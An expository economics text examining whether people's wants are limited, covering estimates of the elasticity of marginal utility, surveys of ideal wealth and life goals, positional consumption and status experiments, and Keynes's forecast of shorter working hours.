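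The confidence interval applies only to the average, and the individual estimates vary widely. Of the estimates from saving, 26 percent were above 5 and 14 percent were negative. A negative η would mean that each extra dollar was worth more than the one before. Averaging removes random errors, but not a mistake that most studies share, such as assuming that people can borrow freely. Hammitt (2026) argues that every method requires strong assumptions, so governments that give extra weight to benefits for poorer people have to choose the weights by judgement.

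The British government uses η to decide how much future benefits are worth today. Future Britons will probably be richer, so an extra pound should be worth less to them. When HM Treasury commissioned a review of its discount rate in December 2025, the rate was 3.5 percent a year, the sum of 0.5 percent for impatience, 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, and expected growth of 2 percent multiplied by an η of 1. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* keeps η at 1 even though it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With an η of 1.5, the rate would be 4.5 percent, and a benefit of £1 million in 30 years would be worth £267,000 today instead of £356,000.

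*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the independent report that followed, uses an η of 1.25 in its main results on catastrophic risk. To compare benefits to rich and poor people, the Treasury's 2018 guidance used Layard and colleagues' estimate, rounded to 1.3. At that value, a pound for someone on half the median income counts as about £2.46, compared with £2 under logarithmic utility.

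In the United States, the research organisation Equitable Growth (2025) published a proposal to cap such weights at 5 for the poorest households and 0.2 for the richest. The caps apply to incomes below about $14,000 and above about $140,000 a year, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. These figures correspond to an η of about 1.4. The proposal caps the weights because researchers know little about the value of extra money outside this income range, which includes about 85 percent of American households.

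### Marginal utility in the 2023 happiness results

Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman’s Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, dispute the case for such weights. They compare two slopes from the 2023 reanalysis by Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers. The slope is 1.92 per unit of log income above $100,000 at the 70th percentile of happiness, and 1.32 below $100,000 at the 30th percentile. They conclude that shifting income from happy rich people to unhappy poorer people would not raise total happiness, and that the data do not support the diminishing marginal utility that redistribution requires.

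The slopes measure the gain from a proportional rise in income, not from an extra dollar, so this conclusion doesn't follow. An extra $1,000 is 2 percent of an income of $50,000 but only 0.5 percent of an income of $200,000. With the slopes Capra and Kniesner chose, it would add about 0.026 points of happiness at the lower income and 0.010 at the higher one. Shifting the money to the poorer person would raise total happiness whenever the richer person's income was more than about one and a half times the poorer person's.

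The results contain one apparent exception to diminishing marginal utility. At the 70th percentile, the slope rises from 1.18 to 1.92 at $100,000, which would mean that an extra dollar is worth more at $120,000 than at $95,000. But when the lines above and below $100,000 had to meet, Arslan found no significant change in slope at the percentiles the joint paper discusses.

### The ceiling implied by an η of 1.26

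When η is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as income grows. With logarithmic utility, where η is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. If η is 1.26, each doubling adds only about 84 percent as much as the last, because it brings twice as many new dollars but each is worth only 42 percent as much. Infinitely many doublings would therefore add only about six times as much utility as the first.

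The table shows what share of the possible gain a person has received as her income grows from any starting level. It uses Layard and colleagues' estimate and both ends of its confidence interval. The logarithm has no upper limit, so the last column gives the gain so far as a multiple of the gain from the first tenfold rise in income.

| Income relative to the start | η = 1.16 | η = 1.26 | η = 1.37 | η = 1 (no ceiling) |
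|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 31% | 45% | 57% | 1 |
| 100 times | 52% | 70% | 82% | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 67% | 83% | 92% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 89% | 97% | 99% | 6 |

If η is 1.26, someone who starts at $20,000 a year would get 70 percent of the possible gain in utility from extra money at $2 million a year, and 97 percent at $20 billion. If η is 1.61, the meta-analysis average, she would get 75 percent at $200,000.

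Over ordinary incomes, however, even a curve with an η of 1.26 is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic one. If the two curves meet at $14,000 and $140,000, they differ most at an income of about $44,000, by only about 7 percent of the total gain. In Layard and colleagues' surveys, a tenfold rise in income goes with an average gain of about 1.4 points out of 10, so the curves differ by at most about a tenth of a point. A large survey can detect a gap that small, but a slight tendency for middle-income people to give more cheerful answers could also produce one.

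The ceiling also depends on η staying the same at incomes far above those in the surveys. If η were 1.26 up to $140,000 a year and 0.9 above that, utility would have no ceiling, although Layard and colleagues' results would look much the same. Utility would have a ceiling if η were 0.9 at ordinary incomes and 2 among billionaires, but the surveys would not show it.

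## Surveys that ask people how much they want

Estimates of η can't show whether people ever stop wanting more, but some researchers have asked people directly. Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people in 33 countries how much money they wanted in their "absolutely ideal life", and published the answers in 2022.

### Choosing a lottery prize

Respondents first imagined their ideal life, without worrying about whether they could achieve it. They then chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 in local currency to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Every lottery had the same odds, so choosing a smaller prize didn't improve the chance of winning. The researchers used lotteries because people who imagine earning a fortune may think of long hours, risky investments or even crime, and ask for less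 (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*).

In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, describes two separate groups of answers. Many people chose $1 million or $10 million, and very few chose $1 billion, but a large minority chose $100 billion. Bain and Bongiorno treat this minority as having unlimited wants. This minority made up less than a quarter of all respondents, and its share by country ranged from 8 percent in China to 39 percent in Indonesia.

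People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education, social class, political views and a country's level of economic development made little difference. The top prize was more popular in countries where people emphasize group life more and are more accepting of inequality. In the United Kingdom, which ranks fairly low on both, fewer than 20 percent chose it.

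Because the odds were equal, the question tests for satiation in the strict sense. Neither diminishing marginal utility nor a ceiling on utility is a reason to prefer $10 million to $100 billion. If their answers are taken literally, most respondents had a point beyond which more money would add nothing to their ideal life, or would make it worse.

That conflicts with a logarithmic utility curve. On such a curve, winning $100 billion is almost five times as good as winning $10 million for someone who expects to earn $1 million over the rest of her life. The larger prize would be about twice as good if η is 1.26, and only 10 percent better if η is 2. With a high η, even a slight drawback to being very rich could make the smaller prize more attractive.

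### Reasons for choosing less

Some people may choose a smaller prize because a fortune brings trouble, such as publicity, relatives asking for money and the risk of kidnapping. The lottery format removes the effort of becoming rich, but winners would still face these problems. They could escape most of them by giving the money away, but that takes work too. Someone who chose $10 million for this reason doesn't want more money, given the trouble that comes with it, but might still want more of what money buys.

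Respondents may also have reported how much their ideal life would cost rather than the most money they would want. A woman who adds up the cost of a house, early retirement and her children's education might arrive at $3 million and choose the next prize up, even if she would accept more.

People also probably can't picture the larger sums. If $10 million earns 3 percent a year after inflation, it pays $300,000 a year forever, and most people have at least seen on television how someone with that income lives. At the same rate, $100 billion pays $3 billion a year, and hardly anyone knows what spending that would be like. The two most popular prizes were also the third and fourth of the eight, and people who are unsure of an answer often choose one near the middle. Researchers could test for this by offering some respondents prizes from $1 million to $10 trillion. If the most popular answer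 moved up with the range, it would be weak evidence of how much people want.

Some respondents may have chosen a smaller prize to avoid looking greedy, and they gave up nothing by doing so because the prizes were imaginary. Others may have chosen the top prize even though their wants are limited. Someone who wants no more than $50 million loses nothing by choosing $100 billion if she can leave the rest in the bank.

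Bain and Bongiorno also asked respondents to name the most important change they would make with the money. People who chose $100 billion were more likely to mention helping others or solving social problems, although most still said they would use it for themselves. But when this group ranked their values, they gave no more weight than other respondents to other people's welfare, and more weight to their own interests. Bain calls this inconsistent, but the size of the prize may explain it, because a person with $100 billion would soon run out of things to buy for herself.

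Anyone who chose $10 million could have had the same chance at $100 billion and given away the other $99.99 billion. Some may have thought of this and not wanted the responsibility. But the question was about the respondent's own ideal life, so many people probably never thought about giving money away. Their answers are better evidence of how much they want for their own use than of how much they want in total.

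A limit of $10 million is also far more than most people will ever have. Giving that much to all eight billion people in the world would take $80,000 trillion, several hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. The results are therefore evidence against the textbook claim that everyone's wants are unlimited, but not against scarcity. Bain and Bongiorno suggest that policies to limit wealth and growth to protect the environment may fit people's ideals better than commonly believed. That may be true of limits on billionaires, but the limits people chose would still let most people consume far more than they do now.

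### Ten goods over sixteen years

According to Bain, economists responded to the lottery study by pointing to earlier work by Easterlin, who had used a long-running American survey to study how wants change as people acquire more. Interviewers from the Roper polling organisation showed people a list of about 24 items and asked which were part of "the good life – the life you'd like to have", and then which they already had. Ten of the items on the list were consumer goods: a home, a yard, a car, a second car, a vacation home, a swimming pool, foreign travel, a colour television, a second colour television and "really nice clothes".

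Easterlin (2003), in *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being*, compared Roper's 1978 and 1994 surveys. Roper interviewed different people each time, so Easterlin compared groups born in roughly the same years. The table shows the average number of goods people in each group had and wanted.

| Age in 1978, then in 1994 | Goods owned | Goods wanted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29, then 30–44 | 1.7, then 3.1 | 4.4, then 5.6 | 2.7, then 2.5 |
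| 30–44, then 45–59 | 2.5, then 3.2 | 4.3, then 5.4 | 1.8, then 2.2 |
| 45–59, then 60 and over | 3.0, then 3.2 | 4.4, then 5.0 | 1.4, then 1.8 |

People acquired more goods over the sixteen years, but they continued to want about two more than they had. Many of the new wants were for things that few people ever got. In the youngest group, the share who considered a vacation home part of the good life rose from 26 to 47 percent, but only 3 percent had one by 1994. Easterlin concluded that people form about as many new material wants as they satisfy.

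He found a different pattern for children. Among people in the youngest group who wanted children, the average number they had rose from 1.0 to 2.0, while the number they wanted rose only from 2.3 to 2.4. So the same method can detect a want that stays nearly constant as people come closer to satisfying it.

It is less clear that owning more goods made people want more. In 1978, the oldest of the three age groups owned almost twice as many goods as the youngest but wanted no more than the youngest did. People aged 30 to 44 wanted 4.3 goods in 1978 and 5.6 in 1994. Something that affected everyone, such as advertising or falling prices, could have raised wants at every age. Bain reports that the share of respondents who wanted wealth also rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. He links this to cuts in public services that made people rely more on their own money, though many other things changed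 in those years.

Easterlin would reply that people of different ages also had different upbringings. Plagnol and Easterlin (2008), in *Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction*, warn that people who grew up during the Depression may have had modest wants ever since, which could hide a tendency for wants to grow with possessions. They analysed nine rounds of the survey between 1978 and 2003, with nearly 18,000 respondents, and allowed for year of birth. People with more education wanted slightly more goods but owned many more, so they came closer to having what they wanted. Later generations owned more than earlier ones had at the same age, yet fell further short of what they wanted.

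At any one time, better-off people have fewer unmet wants, but unmet wants do not disappear as the whole country gets richer, a pattern that resembles the Easterlin paradox.

### The 2024 reanalysis

Bain thought Easterlin's evidence was weak. He said that Easterlin chose particular age groups and years without a clear reason, sometimes used education in place of income although the survey had asked about income, and relied on some results that were not statistically significant. In their 2024 reanalysis, Bain and Bongiorno used all 11,865 respondents and their reported incomes. About a third of respondents already had all of the ten goods that they wanted, and people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants on average.

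These results conflict with Easterlin's less than they seem to. If a third of people had everything they wanted on the list and the rest lacked three goods each, people would still lack two goods on average. Easterlin's earlier work also implies that richer people have fewer unmet wants. *Income and Happiness* (Easterlin 2001) reports that among people aged 18 to 29 in the 1978 survey, income had a correlation of 0.21 with the number of goods they owned but −0.01 with the number they wanted. Among older people, the correlation between income and goods wanted was at most 0.14.

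The disagreement is mainly about what insatiability means. Bain and Bongiorno show that many people already had everything they wanted from the list when Roper interviewed them. Easterlin claims that new wants appear as people's circumstances improve. To test that for individuals, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly and see whether those with no unmet wants soon developed new ones.

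Journal referees also objected to the reanalysis because ten goods can't cover everything people want. A man with a house, two cars and a pool may want nothing more on the list but still want a boat. Bain answers that Easterlin used the same ten goods, so economists who accept Easterlin's conclusions can't fairly reject a fuller analysis of the same list.

That reply is only partly convincing, because a short list weakens the evidence for satiation more than the evidence against it. The list leaves out many of the things rich people are likely to want next, so they will seem to run out of wants even if they haven't. Easterlin found growing wants even though a short list makes them harder to detect. But his result shows only that wants can outpace possessions on average over sixteen years, not that everyone's wants are insatiable.

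Bain and Bongiorno's second answer is stronger. The survey also asked whether "a lot of money" or a job that pays much more than average was part of the good life, and money can buy things that are not on the list. Only about half of respondents wanted either. No more than 7 percent of any group in Easterlin's tables said they had a lot of money, so hardly any of the other half can have left it out because they already had plenty.

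However, people who leave "a lot of money" out of the good life may still want more than they have. A nurse, for example, might think that riches have no place in a good life and yet want a raise. The word "good" may also have encouraged people to say what they admire rather than what they want.

### Whether people's limits would last

Even people who sincerely name a limit might want more once they reach it. Easterlin argues that people judge an imagined future by the wants they have now and do not expect those wants to grow. If he is right, a teacher who chooses $10 million is choosing what would satisfy her current wants, which might grow after she has had the money for a few years.

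Some evidence suggests that limits do rise with income. In a 1987 poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Rich Get Richer?*, Americans earning more than $100,000 a year said they would need $250,000 a year to fulfil all their dreams, while average Americans said $50,000. The affluent also thought they needed $50,000 just to get by, compared with $20,000 for everyone else. The affluent respondents all lived in six large cities, where prices were probably higher, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in the incomes they said would fulfil their dreams. The millionaires in Donnelly and colleagues' study also tended to name a multiple of what they already had.

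Easterlin also cites the sociologist Lee Rainwater, who studied how much money Americans thought a family of four needed to get along. Between 1950 and 1986, the amount rose in proportion to actual incomes. An earlier analysis covering 14 years had found that the amount rose by only about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income.

The poll of affluent Americans can't show that getting richer made their dreams more expensive, because people with expensive dreams may work harder to become rich. Bain and Bongiorno found no link between a country's economic development and the share of its people with unlimited wants, though one might expect a link if wealth made people insatiable. But they could have missed a rise in people's limits, because each prize in their survey was ten times the last, and steps that large are too coarse to detect wants that merely double.

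### Ideal happiness, health and length of life

People might want a limited amount of money only because they want limited amounts of the things it helps them get. For *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), Hornsey and colleagues surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then 6,239 people in 27 countries, about several of these things. Respondents chose how much health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem they wanted, from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum). Medical Xpress' *Around the world, people have surprisingly modest notions of the 'ideal' life* (2018) reports that they typically chose about 70 to 80, although many more chose the maximum for health than for happiness.

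Respondents' ideals for intelligence and lifespan were also modest. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but well within the normal human range. On average, people wanted to live to 90. When the researchers offered an imaginary pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose to only 120.

Matthew Hornsey, who led the research, started it with Bain to find out whether people want as much as possible of every good thing or prefer a balance. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he concludes that most people's idea of perfection includes some darkness as well as light. He adds that they may be right, because some desirable traits seem to reduce well-being when people have too much of them.

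If respondents meant their answers literally, the answers show satiation in goods that people want for their own sake. A person whose ideal happiness is 75 would prefer 75 to 95. But she may have taken 100 to mean feeling cheerful even at her mother's funeral, and 100 percent freedom to mean living in a country without laws. In that case, she rejected a strange kind of life rather than a larger amount of something good.

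Years of life are easier to interpret. The pill added about 30 years to the typical answer, so fear of frailty partly explains why people wanted fewer years if they aged normally. It doesn't explain why they stopped at 120. Some may have expected to outlive everyone they loved, since the pill was only for them. Others may have chosen the highest age that seemed realistic, since 120 is close to the longest human life on record. A 40-year-old who picks 120 might still want to keep living when she reaches that age, if she is still young and healthy.

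Answers also varied with culture. Hornsey and colleagues classed China, Hong Kong, India and Japan as holistic cultures, where religions and philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism treat opposites as parts of a whole. People in holistic cultures chose lower levels of every personal good than people elsewhere, but their ideals for society, such as equality of opportunity or national security, showed no such difference. An emphasis on group life does not seem to explain the lower personal ideals, because people in Indonesia and the Philippines, which share that emphasis but are not holistic, answered similarly to people in other non-holistic countries.

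Holistic traditions might also help explain the lottery results. The top prize was generally more popular in countries that emphasise group life, but China had the smallest share choosing it and Indonesia the largest. Russia's result is harder to explain this way, because Hornsey and colleagues classed the country as non-holistic, yet only 11 percent of Russians chose $100 billion in the larger of the two lottery surveys.

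## Goods valued for having more than others

Bain and Bongiorno's respondents chose a lottery prize without knowing what anyone else would win. A man who says $10 million would be enough might change his mind if all his neighbors won $100 million. If people want some things mainly to have more than others, or at least not less, the amount that satisfies them depends on what others have and may keep rising.

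The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that people buy visible luxuries to show their status, which he called conspicuous consumption. Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that economic growth can't satisfy such wants for everyone, because only a few people can have the best jobs or the quietest beaches. Robert Frank added in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people care most about their rank in small local groups, such as the staff of one firm.

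Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, uses the example of a suit for a job interview. If some candidates start wearing expensive tailored suits, the others look worse by comparison and may have to buy them too. Once every candidate has bought one, they all have less money and the same chance of getting the job as before.

Frank also quotes Adam Smith's remark that even a poor day-labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. That want depends on what other people wear, but a linen shirt satisfies it. Wanting to keep up differs from wanting to be ahead, because everyone can keep up at the same time.

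### What happens when everyone's income doubles

One way to write the idea as a formula is

u = (1 − γ) log x + γ log (x / x̄)

where x is a person's income and x̄ (x-bar) is the average income in her society. The first part depends only on what she has, and the second on how it compares with the average. The weight γ (gamma) is the share of the benefit from a small raise that comes from gaining on other people. If γ is 0, she doesn't care what others earn, and if it is 1, she cares only about the comparison.

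Suppose a woman earns $50,000 and the average is $40,000, so her income is 1.25 times the average. If everyone's income doubles, she earns $100,000 and the average is $80,000. The ratio is still 1.25, so the second part of the formula has not changed. Her want for a higher relative income is as strong as before, but she now needs another $20,000 to reach 1.5 times the average, up from $10,000 before the doubling.

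The first part does increase. If γ is 0.45, doubling everyone's income gives her 55 percent of the benefit she would get from doubling hers alone. Growth would be useless to her only if γ were 1, as in the extreme version of the social comparison account of the Easterlin paradox.

### Choosing between imaginary worlds

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure such concerns in 1998 by asking Americans to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About 48 percent preferred the first world, as would anyone whose γ is greater than one third under the formula above.

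Only 20 percent of respondents preferred one week of holiday when others had none to two weeks when others had four. Concern with relative standing was strongest for physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor.

A single question can show only whether a person's γ is above or below some value. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, therefore asked 325 students in Costa Rica a series of them. In each question, the students chose which of two societies would make an imaginary grandchild most content. Choosing for a grandchild was meant to help them set aside their own circumstances. In the first society, the grandchild always earned 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000) and the average income was 360,000. In the second, the average was 240,000 and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 to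 200,000 over the series. The point at which a student switched to the first society showed roughly how much income she would give up for a better relative position.

The researchers asked similar questions about four goods, which the grandchild's employer would provide. The table gives the average γ for each. The last column leaves out students who chose the better relative position every time for every good, and those who never chose it for any, since they may have been following a simple rule instead of thinking about each choice.

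| Good | Average γ | Without students who followed one rule throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Cars | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.45 | not reported |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Holidays | 0.41 | 0.38 |

These figures are evidence against the view that only relative income matters. If that view were true, γ would be 1 for everything people spend extra money on, because γ for income is an average of γ for the things it buys. But even for housing and cars, nearly half the value was absolute.

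Insurance and holidays, which economists usually treat as private matters, had a surprisingly high γ of 0.41. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that people might feel less secure if most others were better insured. They also note that the survey made all goods equally visible, although in practice neighbours can see a car but not an insurance policy. *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) found a sharper contrast in a random sample of Swedes, for whom income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not.

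### What the answers depend on

Some of the individual answers behind the averages are odd. In the last of Alpizar and colleagues' income questions, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones in the first society, where the average was 360,000, and 200,000 in the second, where the average was 240,000. The grandchild earned 83 percent of the average in both, yet 31 percent of the students chose the second society, giving up a third of the grandchild's income for no gain in the ratio. They may have cared about the gap in colones, which fell from 60,000 to 40,000, or they may have stopped weighing the amounts.

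At the other extreme, 22 percent preferred the first society even when the grandchild would earn 300,000 colones in both. Their choice made other people richer without raising the grandchild's income. Some may have wished those people well, despite instructions to consider only the grandchild, or assumed that a richer society would have better schools and hospitals. In all, over half of the students gave answers that are hard to explain as a trade-off between absolute and relative income.

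The amounts offered also matter. Frank's version of the question compares earning $110,000 when others earn $200,000 with earning $100,000 when others earn $85,000. Anyone with a γ above about 0.11 should choose the second, so choosing to earn more than others takes much less concern with status here than in Solnick and Hemenway's survey.

Respondents may also make assumptions about prices. If everyone else earns four times as much, they will probably bid up the price of land and childcare, so a person who cares nothing about status might still expect to live better among poorer neighbours. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) told 1,552 people in Germany that prices would be the same in both worlds. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month when others had €2,000, or €4,000 when others had €6,000. Only 32.8 percent chose the first option, although anyone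 with a γ above 0.26 would prefer it. Among the Costa Rican students, 52 percent had a γ above 0.25. The Germans could also say they had no preference, which probably accounts for some of the difference, and they were not all students.

Behringer and colleagues checked whether these answers reflect social comparison. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the better relative position for every item except debt. The link for leisure was no longer significant after adjusting for income, age, education, satisfaction with income, work ethic, and views about growth and the environment, but the other links held.

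It is unclear whether people care more about status as they get richer, as one might expect if Keynes was right that absolute needs can be met while relative ones remain. In the German survey, people who were more satisfied with their income were somewhat more likely to choose the better relative position, but the result was significant only with all the adjustments. In Costa Rica, students with richer parents cared less about relative income, possibly because they were comparing themselves with other rich families rather than with the national average.

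All these choices were hypothetical, and real ones may show less concern with rank. A nurse who moves from Manila to London may go from well above the average income to below it, and many people make moves like that. But if she still compares herself with her friends at home, moving improves her relative position too. In Japan, the economist Andrew Clark and his co-authors found that hypothetical choices and reported happiness implied a similar trade-off between a person's own income and other people's. That agreement is one reason to take the hypothetical choices seriously.

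### Spending that other people can see

If people care about relative position, their spending should respond to what others buy, especially on things others can see. In a field experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues (2018), people wanted a platinum credit card even when its practical benefits were no better than another card's, and they used it mostly where others would notice.

The Dutch Postcode Lottery provides another test. It awards cash and a new BMW to ticket holders in a randomly drawn postcode. Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that non-players who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than other non-players. Envy is one explanation, but a neighbour might also have bought a winner's old car at a good price.

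Laboratory experiments can rule out such explanations by using a good with no practical value. In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), participants earned money by doing a task and could spend some of it on digital decals, which did nothing except appear on other participants' screens. In later rounds, participants could change their purchase after seeing what the others in their group had bought.

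Participants spent about one unit more on decals for each extra unit their peers spent on average. They also spent more when their peers could identify them than when everyone was anonymous. But anonymous participants bought decals too, so the wish to impress others can't be the whole explanation. How much a participant had earned made little difference. Some may have bought decals because there was little else to do in the experiment, but boredom would not explain why they matched their peers so closely.

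Freer and colleagues used the results to compare theories of status. Few people spent just enough to overtake someone, as they should have if they cared only about rank. Nor did spending become smaller and more uniform over time, as it should have if people simply wanted to fit in. The theory that fit the results best assumes that people compare themselves with each peer separately, that falling behind hurts more than getting ahead pleases, and that each further unit of a lead or a shortfall matters less than the one before.

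Frank thinks the same process has raised spending across the United States. When the richest families build bigger houses, families just below them start to find their own houses small, and so on down the income scale. He calls this an expenditure cascade. The median newly built house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, although by his account the median family's income barely changed. But families who buy new houses tend to be richer than average, and the incomes of richer families did rise.

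His other evidence comes from 181 school districts. He and two colleagues measured inequality by dividing the income of a family richer than 95 percent of the district by that of the median family. Each one-unit increase in this ratio was associated with a median house price about $38,000 higher, after adjusting for median income, the share of retired people and school spending. That is a large difference, since the median price averaged just under $125,000. However, rich families could raise prices by competing for the same land, even if nobody compared houses.

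Frank's argument doesn't depend on envy, as its best example shows. In the United States, better schools tend to be in places with more expensive houses, so parents who want only an average school for their child must spend about as much on housing as other parents do. If other parents spend more, they have to spend more too, so no fixed amount of spending is enough to satisfy even this limited want.

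### Learning one's income rank

Surveys often find that people are less satisfied when others around them earn more, but neighbours and colleagues also share other things that could affect their satisfaction. In *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?*, Metsälampi, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead changed what people knew about their income rank. They asked 6,642 mid-career Finns to guess their rank in five groups: people in their occupation, at their education level, of their age, in their municipality and in the whole country. They then told some participants their true rank in one of these groups, chosen at random.

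People who had overestimated their rank became less satisfied with their disposable income when they learned their true rank, relative to similar people who had not learned theirs. For national rank, however, the effect was close to zero. Nobody's income had changed, so the drop in satisfaction must have come from the comparison. The researchers measured satisfaction immediately after telling people their rank, so the result is better evidence that rank matters to people than that the effect lasts.

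Other participants chose which rank to learn. About 45 percent chose their occupation, roughly 20 percent each chose age and education, and only 5.4 percent chose the country. This supports Frank's claim that people compare themselves mainly with those in similar positions. Studies using the national average, including the survey in Costa Rica, may therefore underestimate how much relative position matters.

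Participants who chose to learn their income rank by occupation, education or age tended to pick a group in which they thought they ranked lower than in most of the others. People who wanted only the pleasure of ranking high should have picked a group in which they expected to rank higher. Almost a third of participants wanted to check whether their income was as low as they suspected, and a fifth expected to use the information. Metsälampi and colleagues conclude that most were looking for something they could act on, such as a reason to ask for a raise. An engineer who discovers that other engineers earn more may want a higher salary because she now knows she can get one, even if she doesn't want to outrank anybody.

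### Who compares with whom

People compare themselves with those around them, so the effect of a change in incomes depends on who knows whom. Allmis, Elliott and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mobile but Miserable* by looking at social mobility, meaning how little children's incomes depend on their parents' incomes. The correlation between mobility and well-being was 0.27 in the least mobile third of US counties and −0.08 in the most mobile third.

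They explain this with a model in which people are unhappy when they consume less than their friends. Greater mobility narrows the gap between equally able people from rich and poor families, but widens the gap between people who grew up together and differ in ability. More mobility therefore does more good than harm when mobility is low and the first gap is large, but makes things worse when mobility is high and the second gap is larger.

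The model also implies that mixing people from rich and poor families helps when mobility is high, because people make friends with others of similar ability, who earn about as much as they do. When mobility is low, mixing hurts, because it gives poor people richer friends whose incomes they can't match.

In *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026) simulated people who got used to changes in income, as the theory of hedonic adaptation predicts, but also compared themselves with others in a network. Comparison often prevented the simulated people from fully recovering after a loss of income. Some temperamentally happy people with low incomes became stuck at a lower level of well-being. This happened slightly less when people compared themselves mainly with others on similar incomes.

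Neither result is strong evidence about real people. A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, and mobile counties differ from others in many ways. Dignum and colleagues built comparison and adaptation into their simulation, so it shows what those assumptions imply rather than whether they are true. But both models show that a want can depend on other people and still be limited. In Allmis and colleagues' model, nobody gains from having more than her friends, so someone who has as much as her richest friend wants nothing more from the comparison until that friend gets richer.

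### Whether status makes demand endless

The argument that wants are insatiable because people will always want to outdo one another is partly sound. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) defines a buyer's status as the share of people who have something worse, plus half the share who have the same. If everyone buys the same car, each person's status is 0.5. If half of them switch to a better one, their status rises to 0.75 and the others' falls to 0.25, so the average is still 0.5. If the others then switch too, everyone is back at 0.5 with a more expensive car. Since no increase in total wealth can raise the average, competition for rank could absorb any amount of resources without satisfying more people than before.

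The value of status to each person can still be limited. On this definition, nobody's status can exceed 1, so a person who cares only about rank has bounded utility. Once she is at the top, she needs more only if someone threatens to catch up. The theory that best fitted Freer and colleagues' results also limits the value of a lead over any one peer, which it sets at 1 − e^(−cd), where d is the size of the lead and c is a constant. With a c of 0.6, which the researchers use as an illustration, a lead of 5 units provides 95 percent of the maximum satisfaction. The experiment supports the idea that each further increase in a lead matters less, but the ceiling comes from the formula the researchers chose. Under the formula with γ, the value of a higher relative income has no limit.

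A person's demand for resources can be endless even if the value she gets from status is bounded. She may be content with a lead of 5 units, but if her rivals keep spending more, she has to spend more to keep it. Whether they do depends partly on what else they could do with the money. In Freer and colleagues' experiment, people who earned more did not spend noticeably more on decals, which suggests that status spending need not grow just because people get richer. However, the sums were small and the experiment was short.

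People can also compete for status without using many resources. Chess players, for example, compete intensely for rank with only a board and pieces. The American respondents cared most about relative standing in looks and praise. In Germany, a child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the better relative position than the higher absolute level. A decal costs almost nothing to produce, however much people will pay for it, and whoever receives the money can spend it on something useful.

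But a cheap contest can become expensive once people can buy an advantage. Frank describes a 13-year-old girl from a poor family in Illinois whose classmates mocked her overbite, and who begged her parents to send her to an orthodontist. He points out that crooked teeth were not a sign of a family's position in Adam Smith's day, because even rich parents could not have them straightened. Parents who care about a child's relative IQ can likewise spend large sums on tutors.

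Societies can also make status competition less expensive. If everyone's house were 10 percent smaller, nobody's would look smaller by comparison, and families could spend the savings on something else. Frank proposes higher taxes on top incomes for this reason. Alpizar and colleagues calculate that, if holidays are untaxed, the tax on cars should be about 31 percent of their production price and the tax on housing about 34 percent. These rates depend on how much more positional a good is than holidays, so the tax on insurance would be zero. If everything were equally positional, taxing one good more than another would only move the competition to other goods.

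## Working hours, spending and saving as incomes rise

If people can have enough goods, they should eventually respond to higher incomes by taking more free time instead of buying more. One test is Keynes's forecast, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), that within a century living standards would rise four- to eightfold and the working week would fall to fifteen hours. He thought people would need even that much work mainly to stay contented, since few would know what to do with complete freedom. Living standards have risen roughly as he forecast, but working hours have fallen much less.

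### Keynes's forecast after eighty years

*The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares the forecast with British data up to 2011. In the table, income and spending are adjusted for inflation and set to 100 in 1931.

| Year | Men's paid hours per year | GDP per person | Consumer spending per person | Share of men's waking hours after age 20 spent in paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 | 38.5% |
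| 1951 | 2,333 | 143 | 119 | 35.1% |
| 1971 | 2,157 | 247 | 187 | 30.9% |
| 1991 | 2,044 | 377 | 317 | 26.5% |
| 2011 | 1,840 | 515 | 468 | 22.8% |

By 2011, British income had already reached the range Keynes predicted for 2030, and most other rich countries had grown faster. But men's working hours had fallen by only about a quarter. Keynes expected a fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, which would have been a fall of more than two thirds.

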